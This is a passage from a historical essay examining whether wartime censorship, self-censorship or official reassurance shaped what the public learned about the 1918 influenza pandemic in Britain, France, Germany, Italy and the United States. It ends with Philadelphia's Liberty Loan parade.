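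Newsholme told the meeting that nobody could have foreseen influenza's return in the autumn, but he had prepared plans for exactly that and then cancelled them. Others had foreseen it too. The epidemiologist Major Greenwood (Major was his first name) had compared hospital admissions in the Royal Air Force with the first wave of the 1889 pandemic and found that the two rose and fell in much the same way. Walter Morley Fletcher, who ran the Medical Research Committee, concluded that it would be prudent to prepare for a second wave. In August he published a notice in the *British Medical Journal* asking for observations of influenza, but Newsholme did not see it. After the November meeting, George Newman, then chief medical officer of the Board of Education, called Newsholme "vacillating" and "incompetent" in his diary.

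He published a memorandum in October, even though the war was still going on. By then he had decided it was worth doing, perhaps only because of the death toll.

Health advice and war work also probably conflicted less than he claimed. The Ministry of Munitions sent sick staff home immediately, disinfected the throats of people who had been near them, and had windows opened at lunchtime. It reported no severe pneumonia and only one death of a male employee among 20,000 staff. Honigsbaum infers from this that the precautions worked. That is hard to tell without a comparable ministry that took no precautions, and disinfecting throats probably did not help. But the ministry, which was responsible for supplying the army, evidently thought it could manage without the sick staff.

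During the summer wave, James Niven, Manchester's medical officer of health, distributed handbills explaining that the disease was infectious and urging the sick to keep away from others. Newsholme had given the *Mail* similar advice, but Niven warned the city directly and in his own name. He was working under the same wartime laws, so those laws did not prevent a health officer from warning the public.

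The war left Britain short of doctors, with more than half of its medical personnel on military duty in 1918. In March 1916 the Local Government Board had asked the Treasury to pay for a reserve of medical staff in case of epidemics, and the Treasury had agreed. When a member of Parliament raised the shortage in the autumn of 1918, the minister of national service replied that the army had considered the possibility of an epidemic when it took doctors. Medical officers in London were less confident. One, in the report that praised the press, also wrote that the shortage of doctors and nurses had hindered fuller measures. Another report, in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, left most prevention to individuals, while the authorities concentrated on education, overcrowding and the ventilation of public places.

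### France

French censors read newspapers before publication and could have removed all mention of influenza, but they did not do so consistently. Balinska and Rizzo (2009), in *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics*, report that in August 1918 *Le Figaro*, a leading Paris newspaper, described influenza as undoubtedly worse in France than anywhere else in Europe. The date is slightly odd, because the second wave was only just beginning in August and the statement would fit October better. In either month, it would be difficult to reconcile with the idea that censors banned all news of influenza.

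France's allies knew about the disease there. Newsholme mentioned the French outbreaks to the *Daily Mail* in June, and in October a British minister cited the death rate in Paris to reassure the House of Commons.

French newspapers also used influenza as propaganda. In an often-quoted item of July 1918, *Le Matin* reported that the disease was mild in France, that French troops were resisting it marvellously, and that the Germans seemed badly affected. It was fair to call the disease mild, since few people died in the first wave, but the claim about the troops was misleading. In May the French army had been evacuating between 1,500 and 2,000 influenza cases from the front every day (Wever and van Bergen, 2014, *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War*). The first wave was subsiding by July, so the journalist may have seen fewer sick soldiers than he would have in May.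 He may also have had no idea how many there had been, since the army was unlikely to tell him.

Newspapers could have printed such articles without being ordered to. A censor could have brought them about by cutting the number of sick French soldiers from a report and passing a paragraph about sick Germans. A patriotic editor could have made the same choices without a censor.

The French army's name for influenza, "disease eleven", is weaker evidence that the disease was concealed than it sounds. History Campus, a history website, says that French doctors used the name to avoid public panic, but its short article cites no document from 1918. The name would have hidden the disease from the public only if it appeared where families or journalists could read it, such as in a letter about a soldier's death. It may have been only a number in a list of diagnoses. A French medical form from 1918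 with that list printed on it would settle the question.

### Germany

In Germany, as elsewhere, the number of sick soldiers was military information. A censor who removed the number of sick civilians in Leipzig would have been protecting public morale rather than military information, and the War Ministry's guidelines were loose enough to allow that.

Civilians did not need newspapers to notice the epidemic. In Leipzig, for instance, the authorities alerted residents by restricting social gatherings and recommending personal precautions, although they later felt that neither measure had done much to slow the disease. According to Balinska and Rizzo, German doctors were pessimistic and frustrated, while those in Britain and France were confident that they could control the situation.

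The German army recorded more than 700,000 influenza cases and reportedly lost 14,000 men, a death rate of about 2 percent. The United States Army lost around 45,000 men from just over a million cases, or more than 4 percent. Wever and van Bergen warn that military censorship may have lowered the published death counts in every army. The German figure does look low, but it could be accurate if a larger share of the German cases came from the mild first wave, when fewer patients died.

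General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the German army with Paul von Hindenburg, recalled after the war that every morning in the summer of 1918 he had to listen to his chiefs of staff recite the number of influenza cases and complain about the weakness of their troops. He added that the disease often left men weaker than the doctors realised. Writers have used such remarks to suggest that influenza ruined Germany's 1918 offensives, its last attempt to win the war before the Americans arrived in strength.

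The dates do not support the claim that influenza weakened the German offensive as a whole. The Germans attacked on 21 March and again on 9 April, and both attacks had stalled by the end of April. Influenza appeared among British troops in France only that month, and the heavy sickness came later. The attack of 27 May took a great deal of ground while the first wave was spreading. Influenza could well have weakened the attacks of 9 June and 15 July.

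The defenders were sick too. British medical stations admitted 36,473 men of the First Army with influenza between 18 May and 2 July. In late June, according to the poet Siegfried Sassoon, more than half the men in his brigade were too ill to leave their quarters. Influenza could have decided the battles only if it hurt the Germans considerably more than their opponents. This is possible, because the hungry and exhausted Germans may have recovered more slowly, and as attackers they needed fit men on particular days. But it cannot be established from the case counts alone, which come from armies of different sizes over different periods.

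Ludendorff's own words do not fit the theory well. He described chiefs of staff who were worried about what would happen if the *English* attacked, which suggests an army afraid that it could not defend itself. As a defeated general, he also had good reason to blame a disease rather than a bad plan. In October he took some comfort from the disease, noting on the 17th that the Americans were suffering severely from it. Wever and van Bergen conclude that its effect on the course of the war remains unclear. That seems right for the summer attacks, but it can hardly have mattered in those of March and April.

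### Italy

The surviving figures for Italian cities show how hard the second wave would have been to conceal. Berbenni and Colombo (2023), in *The impact of pandemics on labour organization*, give the deaths recorded on some of the worst days of October 1918:

| City | Date | Deaths that day | Usual daily deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples | 7 October | 256 | 45–50 |
| Milan | 10 October | 171 | 38 |
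| Rome | 15 October | 196 | 40–45 |
| Turin | 15 October | 126 | 20–25 |

About four to six times as many people as usual died in each city that day. Berbenni and Colombo write that military censorship rigorously prevented alarming news about the country's health from spreading, and that the official press played down the danger. They rely on earlier historians for this and don't quote any censorship order.

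There is stronger evidence that the authorities censored Italians' letters to relatives abroad, and some of the letters survive. A Sicilian woman wrote to Buenos Aires that hunger, plague and war had come together, and that people in her town, Monterosso, were dying "like animals" without the comfort of family and friends. A censor might have objected to this letter because a German agent in neutral Argentina could read it, or because it described hunger as well as disease. The letter therefore doesn't show how a censor would have treated one that mentioned only influenza.

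Historians of the epidemic also report that *Corriere della Sera*, the leading newspaper in Milan, printed the city's daily deaths until the civil authorities stopped it because the figures frightened people. This would be formal censorship of civilian health news, which is much harder to find in Britain. The order's text, date and signature would show whether it came from the local prefect or from Rome, and whether other cities received the same one.

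Some accounts add that officials restricted death notices, funeral processions and the tolling of church bells. These restrictions had different purposes and should not all be called censorship. A ban on funeral processions keeps mourners from infecting each other, and a health officer might order one in peacetime. Silencing the bells prevents no infections and only stops people from counting the dead or being reminded of them all day. Restricting death notices is more like silencing the bells, though a newspaper short of space might have cut them for its own reasons.

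On 14 September the head office of Credito Italiano, one of Italy's largest banks, sent a private circular to its branch managers. It told them that an infectious fever had appeared in various places, which spread easily but did not constitute "any danger", and that they should consult their doctors and take whatever measures suited local conditions. The bank was writing only to its own managers, so it had no public to reassure. Perhaps its directors had absorbed the official line, or perhaps they were remembering the mild disease of the spring. When an Italian official said something similar in public that month, he may well have believed it.

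Estimates of Italy's influenza deaths range from just over 300,000 to 600,000. Doctors did not have to report influenza, so nobody has a reliable count of cases, and many death certificates were missing or gave the wrong cause. Demographers therefore compare all deaths in the autumn and winter of 1918 to 1919 with the averages from before the war. This method captures deaths that doctors misdiagnosed, but it can also count as influenza deaths some that were caused by tuberculosis, malaria, cholera and typhus, which had worsened during the war. Most of these problems would have existed even without censorship.

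### How the four countries compare

The evidence for formal censorship of civilian health news is strongest for Italy, where it consists of the letters and the report about *Corriere della Sera*. In Britain, censorship seems to have covered little beyond the army, and even there the evidence is a historian's statement, not an actual order. France had the most thorough system for reading newspapers before publication, but its papers still wrote about influenza. It has been suggested, but not shown, that German censors reduced the army's reported deaths.

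Self-censorship is clearest in the British coverage of Lloyd George's illness, because editors had the doctor's bulletins and chose to print something milder. *Le Matin*'s article may be a French example, but it could equally reflect censorship or the journalist's ignorance.

Official reassurance has the least to do with censorship. Newsholme reassured the public in newspapers that were free to contradict him, and by late October they did. Italian readers had less chance of finding the death figures, so the same reassurance would have been harder to check there and probably did more harm.

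All the armies kept fighting through the epidemic, and in that sense every one of these governments put the war first. Newsholme was unusual in telling a room full of doctors that he had withheld a health measure because of the war. British newspapers wrote about the disease more freely than those in the other three countries. But they could attack him for publishing his memorandum late only after people had started dying in large numbers, because in August they had not known the memorandum existed.

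## What American officials and newspapers said, March to October 1918

Early in 1918 Loring Miner, a country doctor in Haskell County, Kansas, reported an unusually severe outbreak of influenza to the US Public Health Service, although influenza was not a reportable disease. His report no longer exists, but John Barry's Smithsonian Magazine article *How the Horrific 1918 Flu Spread Across America* calls it the first recorded notice anywhere of unusual influenza that year. The local newspaper, the *Santa Fe Monitor*, listed the sick by name and remarked that "most everybody" had "lagrippe or pneumonia".

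Barry thinks men from Haskell County carried the disease to Camp Funston. Within two weeks of the first case there in early March, the camp hospital had admitted 1,100 of roughly 26,000 men, and 38 died. That spring, 24 of the 36 largest army camps had outbreaks. Deaths also rose in April in 30 of the 50 largest American cities, according to a passage from Barry's book quoted in The Orcasonian's *The Story of the Deadliest Pandemic in History*. This rise became clear only in hindsight, so officials could hardly have concealed it at the time.

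### Spring and summer coverage

Newspapers paid little attention to the outbreak at Camp Funston. In *Waiting for the Flu*, Dicke (2014) studies what Americans read about influenza before it reached them. He accepts that concern for morale may have been a reason for the sparse coverage, but thinks it more likely that a short outbreak with no visible spread was not very newsworthy.

The War Department published weekly figures on sickness among troops in the United States, and many newspapers printed them without comment. In March and April, influenza, mumps and bronchitis were always the leading causes of illness. Several times in April, the department reported that influenza was epidemic in some southern camps and was leading to pneumonia. It also assured readers that the troops' health was very good and that few of them were dying, which was broadly true then. British military censors, by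 contrast, seem to have stopped news of sickness in the army in France, but such news would have helped the Germans more than sick lists from Kansas or Georgia. In January, however, the reporter Heywood Broun had written from France that influenza was "extremely prevalent" among the American soldiers there.

American newspapers began covering the epidemic in Spain in late May, and within days reported similar outbreaks in northern China and New York City. In July and August, most of their stories about the epidemic concerned Germany. Dicke closely read the two newspapers of Springfield, Missouri, where people first learned of the epidemic on 30 June from a banner headline saying it had delayed the German offensive. He found only slight evidence in the American press that the disease became "Spanish" because Spain's newspapers were uncensored. The early reports mentioned Spain because the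 epidemic seemed to have struck hard there first.

American newspapers wrote about influenza all through the summer of 1918, though mainly as a German problem. Barry's 2005 chapter for the Institute of Medicine is therefore wrong about the United States when it says that the press in the warring countries left out the first wave to avoid hurting morale.

### The secret report from Switzerland

In August the disease returned in Switzerland in a much deadlier form. A US Navy intelligence officer warned in a report stamped "Secret and Confidential" that the Swiss epidemic was "what is commonly known as the black plague", although people were calling it Spanish sickness or grip.

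The stamp is weak evidence of a cover-up, because intelligence officers mark reports secret for many reasons, including to protect their sources. The officer also had the wrong disease, so publishing his report would have spread a false and terrifying diagnosis. The report was valuable because it said that something called influenza was now killing people in large numbers, which would have been useful to the Public Health Service. Barry does not say whether the Navy passed this on, which matters more than whether the public saw it.

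Newspaper coverage fell as the danger grew. In a collection of about 175 newspapers, Dicke found 109 pages that mentioned influenza in July and 52 in August. Yet on 22 August a Springfield newspaper reported an outbreak at an American destroyer base in Ireland. A navy trying to hide influenza would have had more reason to suppress that story than one about Switzerland. The reporter called the disease "not dangerous if taken in hand quickly enough". He also noted that the sick sailors were "probably the best fed persons in Europe", although people generally believed that the new influenza attacked the badly fed.

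### Boston and Camp Devens

The second wave reached the Boston area at the end of August. Camp Devens, an army training base 35 miles from the city, held 45,000 soldiers. Its hospital had room for 1,200 patients and held 84 on 1 September. Six days later a delirious soldier arrived, and doctors diagnosed meningitis. They made the same diagnosis in a dozen more men from his company the next day, and changed it to influenza only as the numbers grew. At the peak, 1,543 soldiers reported ill in one day. The hospital then stopped admitting patients, leaving thousands sick in the barracks. Roy Grist, a doctor there, wrote to a colleague, "We have been averaging about 100 deaths per day."

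Victor Vaughan, a medical school dean who was advising the government, also saw the destruction at Camp Devens, outside Boston (Stern, Cetron and Markel, *The 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic in the United States*, 2010). He wrote privately that civilization could disappear from the earth within weeks if the epidemic kept accelerating. No official said anything like that to the newspapers, but the newspapers did report on Devens. On 20 September the *New York Tribune* reported 5,000 cases at the camp and six deaths there overnight, along with 48 influenza deaths in New England in a day. Six is far below Grist's average, though the two figures may come from different weeks. The *Tribune* put the report on page 9, under the news that Franklin D. Roosevelt, the assistant secretary of the Navy, had pneumonia after influenza. That same week, British editors were describing Lloyd George's influenza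 as a chill.

Lieutenant John J. Keegan, a young Navy doctor at the Chelsea Naval Hospital near Boston, saw how fast the disease was moving through his patients and accurately forecast its spread. In an essay for *American Heritage*, Barry reports that Keegan sent a warning to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that it would probably spread across the whole country and attack 30 to 40 percent of the population.

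### Surgeon General Blue's advice

On 13 September Rupert Blue, the surgeon general and head of the Public Health Service, telegraphed the state health boards to ask whether their states had influenza. He also warned the public that it was striking more quickly and violently than in past outbreaks, and told anyone who fell ill to go home, get to bed and call a physician. The Associated Press distributed the story, and a Springfield newspaper printed it the next day, more than two weeks before the city's first reported death. Dicke points out that Blue's advice would have sounded familiar to anybody who had had a bad case of influenza.

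Later in September, Blue's circular, *"Spanish Influenza"—"Three-Day Fever"—"The Flu"* (1918), explained the disease in questions and answers. It described influenza as "a very contagious kind of 'cold'" from which patients usually recovered in three or four days. It added that the proportion of deaths had generally been low, but that in some places the outbreak was severe and deaths were numerous. E. Thomas Ewing, a historian writing for the National Endowment for the Humanities (2020), found that most newspapers printed the circular in the second and third weeks of October, often under the headline "Uncle Sam's Advice on the Flu". By then many of their readers lived in towns with unprecedented numbers of deaths, which made the cautious text look foolish.

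Barry lists Blue first among the officials he says were lying, because Blue told the public, "There is no cause for alarm if precautions are observed." This was certainly bad guidance, since many people who took precautions died. But it was a lie only if Blue knew better, and his other statements suggest he thought the disease was dangerous mainly when people were careless. A newspaper version of one of his bulletins, transcribed in Rural NC History's *U.S. Public Health Service Issues Official Health Bulletin on Influenza* (2018), warned that if Americans did not take care, the epidemic would become so widespread that people would soon call it "American" influenza.

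Ewing has a simpler explanation for the optimism. Doctors compared the disease with the pandemic of 1889 and 1890, which many of them remembered, and expected a similar number of deaths. On 22 September the *Evening Star* in Washington made that comparison and concluded that influenza was fatal only "to a slight extent". The same comparison made other doctors more worried. The health officer of Richmond, Virginia, said on 18 September that people's immunity from the earlier epidemic might be wearing off. On 2 October R. L. Ramey, a doctor in El Paso, said there was no use pretending the disease was not serious, because he believed it was killing more people in the United States than the German army was killing in France. Ewing found both statements in newspapers.

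William Gorgas, surgeon general of the Army, is harder to excuse. On 24 September a Springfield newspaper reported on page 1 that he was pleased with the health of the troops. Page 2 of the same issue reported influenza in 25 training camps, up from three and then eight in the previous week's reports. Gorgas may have spoken some days earlier, or he may have meant the army as a whole.

### Did President Wilson ever mention it?

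Writers on the pandemic often state that President Wilson never spoke about it in public. The claim is probably right, since one sentence from a speech or press statement would refute it and none seems to have come to light. It would be more certain if somebody had searched his speeches and the newspapers systematically. One study came close to such a search by accident. Ewing, Gad and colleagues (2014), in *An Epidemiology of Information*, used a computer to group the words that appeared near mentions of influenza in sixteen daily newspapers. The word "wilson" appeared in the results for Philadelphia's *Evening Public Ledger*. They think it referred to the president, but probably in connection with the war.

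Wilson knew about the epidemic, since he had to decide that autumn whether troopships should keep sailing to France. His silence may therefore have been deliberate, but it may also reflect the federal government's limited role in the response. The Metropole's *The Pandemic to End All Pandemics?* (2020) argues that the federal government largely abdicated its responsibility and left the epidemic to states and cities. Rosner (2010), in *Spanish Flu, or Whatever It Is*, similarly finds that local health departments were often on their own. Blue was the federal official who spoke about disease.

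A statement from Wilson would have added little to what newspapers were printing about influenza. But he could have used one to tell mayors that calling off a bond rally was patriotic, a message that would have carried much less weight from a surgeon general.

### Barry's argument that false comfort destroyed trust

Barry blames the war for what officials and newspapers said. He points out that under the Sedition Act people could go to jail for criticising the government, even if what they said was true. Government posters urged the public to report anyone "who spreads pessimistic stories". One architect of the propaganda effort had written that an idea's force came from its power to inspire, and that it mattered very little whether the idea was true or false. Barry argues that health officials working in this atmosphere told half-truths or outright lies to protect morale.

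He finds the same sequence in city after city. Officials first promised to keep the disease out. When it arrived, they insisted it was ordinary influenza, and once people were dying in large numbers, they announced almost daily that the worst was over. New York's health director said most people reported ill with influenza had other bronchial diseases. The head of public health in Los Angeles said there was no cause for alarm if people took ordinary precautions. Chicago's health commissioner said he would do "nothing to interfere with the morale of the community", and added that worry killed more people than the epidemic.

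Barry writes that newspapers were not technically censored but cooperated fully with the government. He cites Camp Pike, Arkansas, where the hospital admitted 8,000 soldiers in four days in October and a doctor wrote of miles of corridors lined with double rows of cots. Seven miles away in Little Rock, a headline in the *Gazette* read, "Spanish influenza is plain la grippe—same old fever and chills."

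Readers could see that this was false, because their neighbours were dying. Barry believes they stopped trusting the authorities and, with nobody to believe, came to fear everything. Volunteers did not come forward, even to take in children whose parents were dead or dying. In Luce County, Michigan, a relative visiting a sick family of five tapped on the window and would talk only from a distance. Only 54 percent of workers turned up at one shipyard in the Northeast and 41 percent at another, although the government had told them they were as important as soldiers. The Red Cross compared the mood in many places to the medieval terror of the Black Death.

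There is good evidence that people were afraid, but much weaker evidence linking that fear to the false statements. People had reason to avoid houses where someone had influenza whatever the mayor had said, and doctors were telling them to keep away from the sick. Many of the missing shipyard workers were probably ill or nursing somebody, since an outbreak typically infected 25 to 40 percent of a community in about six weeks. Barry accepts that the disease would have caused fear anyway, but argues that lost trust turned that fear into panic.

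His best support for this is a remark in the Institute of Medicine chapter that paralysing terror did not seem to appear in the few places where authorities told the truth. He doesn't name the places there. A convincing test would compare them with cities that had similar death rates and less honest officials, because officials may have found it easier to be frank where the epidemic was less frightening.

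### What researchers found in the newspapers

Dicke's study is the most direct challenge to Barry. He searched about 170 newspapers in the Library of Congress's digital collection and found the word "influenza" on 13 pages in September 1917, 514 in September 1918 and more than 4,500 that October. He also read the coverage and found its figures for the sick and dead generally accurate. He concludes that there were probably few attempts to suppress or shape the news.

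Only 58 of the newspapers carried stories about Spanish influenza in September, although the search missed articles that used only "flu" or "grip", and some titles may not have been publishing that month. Coverage was uneven, but it was enough to inform anyone who followed the news. The two Springfield papers printed over three dozen reports in about two weeks. On 26 September one of them reported on its front page that army camps had recorded 5,000 new cases and 155 deaths in one day, under a headline about the epidemic reaching "alarming proportions".

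Dicke is most puzzled that so few people did anything about influenza. Of the September stories he found in places the epidemic had not reached, only one called for a community to prepare, an editorial in the *Ogden Standard* in Utah on 27 September. At the end of the month, Springfield's medical society met to hear an after-dinner talk on diabetes. A month later influenza had killed more than 250 people in the city. Dicke blames "cognitive inertia", meaning that people still thought of influenza as the nuisance they had always known. Reporters joked about it, as nobody did about typhoid or cholera, and one *Tribune* writer called Spanish influenza plain grip "with a little bum tomato sauce on it".

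Either inertia or censorship could explain the missing editorials, because frightened editors would also have left them out. The doctors' dinner is better evidence, because no law stopped a medical society from discussing influenza among its members or arranging for extra nurses. If doctors who had read the reports saw no need to prepare, inertia explains their behaviour better than censorship does.

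Ewing, Gad and colleagues tried to measure the tone of the reporting. For one part of their project they took 723 sentences from eight weekly newspapers, seven American and one Canadian, leaving out obituaries and notices about individual patients. They sorted the sentences by computer into four groups:

| Tone | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Alarmist (stressing the danger and the number of victims) | under 2% |
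| Warning (urging people to take precautions) | 16% |
| Explanatory (neutral information) | 61% |
| Reassuring (playing down the danger) | 21% |

There was more reassurance than warning, which would support Barry, but the method is too rough for such a small difference to be reliable. The program had learned from about 300 sentences labelled by people, and it was right 72 percent of the time on average, according to an account of the project published by the American Historical Association (2014). It tended to label a sentence explanatory when it could not determine the tone, and it classed an advertisement for Rexall cold tablets as reassuring. It also had to assign a single tone to each sentence, including one in a Utah newspaper that said many cases were very mild but nobody knew who would develop a deadly attack.

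The tone of a sentence also doesn't show whether it was true, and Barry objects to false reassurance. Small-town editors who wrote in early October that the disease had not become epidemic locally were usually right.

Ewing and his colleagues examined 24 weeklies, from 22 places in the United States and two in western Canada, and found that information often arrived through families. The *Colville Examiner* in Washington state first mentioned influenza in the camps on 28 September, as the reason a draft call had been cancelled. On 12 October it printed a warning from the state health commissioner. A week later it ran two reports about Colville men who were sick at training camps, and on 26 October it reported that a soldier had died. Weeklies covered the disease heavily only once it reached their own towns, although news from elsewhere had been available for weeks. The researchers conclude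 that the weeklies played a more complex role than Barry or the historian Alfred Crosby describes.

Tomes (2010), in *Destroyer and Teacher*, describes the epidemic as the subject of wide public debate. In a passage republished by the history website Bunk, she writes that newspaper reading had reached an all-time high and that editors already knew disease sold papers. Between spring 1918 and the following winter, readers could follow detailed discussions of what the disease was and how to contain it. They also saw health officials repeatedly having to explain why the standard methods were failing. People may therefore also have lost confidence in officials because their advice did not work, even when the officials giving it were honest.

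Public bodies also ran large education campaigns. GG Archives' *Expert Medical Advice on Influenza* (1918) reprints an article from the time which judged that they were probably doing more to educate people than in any previous epidemic, distributing leaflets through schools and public libraries. *New York State Emergency Preparedness and Response to Influenza Pandemics 1918–2018* records that Hermann Biggs, the state health commissioner, had posters distributed that warned of "a serious epidemic" and threatened people with a fine or prison for coughing without covering their mouths. Leaflets about handkerchiefs could still leave readers unaware of how many people were dying, but printing them shows that officials were not trying to keep the public from thinking about influenza at all.

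*How America's Newspapers Covered Up a Pandemic*, a 2020 article that Bunk also republished, supports Barry's view. It examines Boston, New York and Philadelphia papers from 4 October 1918 and notes that war news led the Boston front pages. This shows that editors thought the war more important, which is unsurprising given that the German army was in retreat. On the same day, the *Bridgeport Times* in Connecticut reported that the epidemic seemed more severe than that of 1890, especially in its effect on "the young and vigorous".

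### The kinds of suppression in the United States

None of these researchers cites an order forbidding American newspapers to report influenza, and the volume of coverage makes a general ban very unlikely. The wartime laws could still have made editors cautious.

Self-censorship of that kind certainly happened in Philadelphia, where editors refused to print doctors' warnings about the parade. Claims that it happened elsewhere are mostly guesses. An editor could have printed the Little Rock headline in good faith, even though it looks like self-censorship, because many doctors also believed the disease was "plain la grippe."

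Official reassurance was by far the most common form of suppression, and newspapers spread it widely. The officials' motives are harder to establish. The Chicago commissioner named morale as a reason, which supports Barry's argument unusually well, but he also seems to have believed the old medical idea that worry could kill. New York's director may have been hiding influenza or may have diagnosed something else, since no laboratory test could have distinguished the two. Barry is right that the public heard a great deal of false reassurance, but he too readily assumes that the officials knew it was false.

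The war also took priority over civilian medical care. The military had taken about half of all American doctors under 45, so even many civilians who learned of the danger had nobody to treat them.

### The rumour that Germany was to blame

On 30 May 1918, a few days after Americans began reading about the epidemic in Spain, Philadelphia's *Evening Public Ledger* ran the headline "Blame U-Boats for Epidemic". According to Dicke, commentators that summer most often blamed either the Germans or the trenches. On 5 July a Springfield newspaper ran a half-joking article from London mentioning a rumour that Germany had developed influenza to sicken the world. The article also made fun of the German-sounding name of Pfeiffer's bacillus. *The Times* of London had raised the possibility of germ warfare ten days earlier.

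The rumour made little sense, since American newspapers were also reporting that influenza had crippled the German army. But stories of a wicked or weakened enemy both appealed to wartime readers, and newspapers needed no prompting from censors to print them.

Reporters often attributed the severity of the disease to poor food, exhaustion and the other hardships of war. This theory was reasonable when the worst reports came from Germany, but it probably did more harm than less respectable explanations. Dicke thinks it helped persuade Americans that they were not in much danger. When influenza reached Springfield at the end of September, the state board of health banned public funerals for its victims. The local newspaper described the ban as a military precaution, because the disease had been spreading among soldiers and in the crowded cities of the East, but the same article mentioned that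 several families in Springfield already had it.

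## Philadelphia and the Liberty Loan parade, September and October 1918

On 28 September 1918, about 200,000 people crowded Broad Street in Philadelphia to watch the parade that opened the city's fourth Liberty Loan drive. Influenza had been in the city for about three weeks, perhaps longer. By early November it had killed about 12,000 Philadelphians, and writers now use the parade as the standard example of officials risking lives for the sake of the war. Most popular accounts blame Wilmer Krusen, the doctor who ran the city's Department of Public Health and Charities. Whether he deserves the blame depends on what he knew by the day of the parade and whether he could have stopped it.

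### The outbreak at the Navy Yard

Philadelphia's health authorities had already dealt with one dangerous outbreak that summer. According to the medical historian James Higgins (2019), in *Homefront Casualties*, the British transport *City of Exeter* came up the Delaware River on 21 June with gravely ill men throughout the ship. The authorities quarantined it before it reached the docks, and specialists treated the crew at Pennsylvania Hospital. Roughly a quarter of the two dozen patients died, but the disease did not spread further. Higgins thinks the isolation may have worked, though he also suggests that the virus could not yet spread easily. Krusen may have credited the isolation alone, because in September he kept promising that isolating the sick would be enough.

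Accounts differ on when the second wave reached Philadelphia. *A Lost History* (Higgins, 2018) reports that doctors at the city's Navy Yard noticed a few cases in the last week of August. *The 1918 Spanish Influenza* (Stetler, 2017) dates its arrival to 6 September, with troops from the Boston Navy Yard, while a retrospective in The Philadelphia Inquirer says 300 sailors landed from Boston on the 7th. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Philadelphia Nurses and the Spanish Influenza Pandemic of 1918* gives 18 September, but that must be when the outbreak became large. By then 800 sailors and marines were ill, according to *Today in Philadelphia*, from the local history site Philadelphia WWI Years.

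The *Evening Bulletin* announced "Spanish Influenza Here" on 14 September. Krusen and A. A. Cairns, the acting head of the city's Bureau of Health, said they were isolating any cases and that there was "no fear of an epidemic of the disease". On 18 September, Krusen reserved 150 beds for the Navy at the municipal hospital for contagious diseases. The first civilian to die was an 89-year-old banker. Krusen told residents that they had nothing to fear as long as the sick were strictly isolated, according to Influenza Encyclopedia's *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania*, part of a University of Michigan history of the epidemic in fifty American cities. He and Cairns advised people to avoid sailors and marines who had recently arrived from Europe, but the infected sailors had come from Boston.

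In a passage of his Smithsonian article reprinted on the blog And Then I Went to Bed (2018), Barry counts Krusen among the officials who lied. He quotes Krusen promising to confine the disease to its present limits and adding, "No concern whatever is felt." Two sailors died the next day, and Krusen blamed "old-fashioned influenza or grip". The promise probably dates from 18 September, because Stetler found death certificates for two sailors, James Keegan and Richard Singleton, who died on the 19th. The certificates give the cause as influenza complicated by pneumonia for Keegan and only pneumonia for Singleton.

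Krusen's diagnosis was wrong, but it soon had scientific support. Paul Lewis, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Phipps Institute, announced that he had found Pfeiffer's bacillus, "the cause of the old form of grip". On 20 September the *Evening Public Ledger* reported that this gave doctors "absolute knowledge" for their fight against the disease. The Influenza Encyclopedia says Krusen may have been "a Pollyanna, but he was not a liar". That seems a fairer judgment of these first statements than Barry's, since researchers at a respected laboratory shared Krusen's belief.

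Philadelphia's newspapers reported the outbreak. On 11 September the *Inquirer* reported that influenza was gripping Boston. On the 19th it printed the headlines "Krusen Not Alarmed" and "Spanish Influenza Sends 600 Sailors to Hospitals Here", along with an American officer's claim that U-boats had released the germs. The next day it reported 853 cases at the Navy Yard.

On 21 September the city's Board of Health temporarily made influenza a reportable disease. The Navy Yard reported another 126 cases that day. The board also began a campaign against coughing, sneezing and spitting in public.

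### The last week of September

On 23 September an *Inquirer* headline read "Spanish Influenza Epidemic Waning". The Influenza Encyclopedia also says that the epidemic seemed to have stalled that week, citing an *Inquirer* story, "Epidemic Slows Up, Deaths Increase", in which the local naval commander was confident that the crest had passed. But the encyclopedia's notes date that story to 1 October, three days after the parade, so it could not have reassured anybody beforehand, though the 23 September headline could have.

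Other headlines that week were more alarming. On Tuesday the 24th the local press reported that Camp Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, was under quarantine, and on Friday the 27th it reported that influenza had reached the shipyards. Pennsylvania also made its first official report of influenza to the US Public Health Service that Friday, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. In Boston, the health authorities had recorded 41 deaths on the 18th. An attentive reader could have seen the danger coming from the newspapers alone. However, the warnings were scattered among reassuring stories, and an official who wanted to believe that the outbreak was over could find a headline that supported this view.

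The health department seems to have had some doubts of its own. According to Penn Nursing's *1918 Flu timeline*, the department advised people before the parade to avoid crowds but did not ban gatherings.

### The parade

The government had asked Philadelphia to raise $259 million in the fourth loan drive, according to PhillyVoice's *100 years ago, 'Spanish flu' shut down Philadelphia* (2018). PhillyVoice also reports that organisers expected about 10,000 spectators at the parade. That number is puzzlingly low for the largest parade of its kind in the country, since Higgins estimates that 12,000 people marched in it.

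The parade covered 23 blocks. A float carried an aeroplane under construction, bombers circled overhead while anti-aircraft guns fired harmless shells at them, and boys climbed over a British tank. Speakers moved through the crowd selling bonds. According to Philadelphia WWI Years, they would ask whether anybody had lost a son, husband or brother. When a woman raised her hand, the speaker would tell the people around her, "This woman has given her all. What will you give?" The governor and the mayor reviewed the marchers at the end. Afterwards many spectators went to singalongs and saloons, where influenza probably spread more easily than on an open street.

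The Navy Yard sent 3,000 sailors, marines and yeowomen (women serving in the Navy), who stopped at every block to perform drills. This is hard to reconcile with the defence that the epidemic seemed confined to the yard. If Krusen believed that, he had a good reason to ask the Navy to keep its people out of the parade, even if the rest of it went ahead.

That afternoon's *Evening Bulletin* began its front-page story, "This is a great day in Philadelphia." Deep inside, it reported that influenza had struck Thomas Harlacker, a 30-year-old policeman, and that the city had 118 new cases in the last day. It also carried a warning from Krusen that if people were careless, "thousands of cases may develop and the epidemic may get beyond control."

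By the afternoon of the parade, Krusen had publicly warned that the epidemic could get out of control. The warning came too late to keep many people at home, and he tied the danger to their carelessness rather than to the crowd. But it shows that a newspaper was willing to print such a warning even on the day of a patriotic parade.

### How many cases officials knew about

Estimates of the number of cases before the parade range from 47 to more than a thousand, mostly because they count different people.

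Sources differ on how many influenza cases Philadelphia had before the parade. The Influenza Encyclopedia reports only a few dozen civilian cases on the eve of the parade. Buckalew, writing in a neighbourhood newsletter, gives 47 reported cases in the city, plus 600 men in the naval hospital. PhillyVoice gives 525 cases and 70 deaths. Stetler cites a newspaper report of 20 September that put the total at about 1,200 cases across the city, including those at the Navy Yard.

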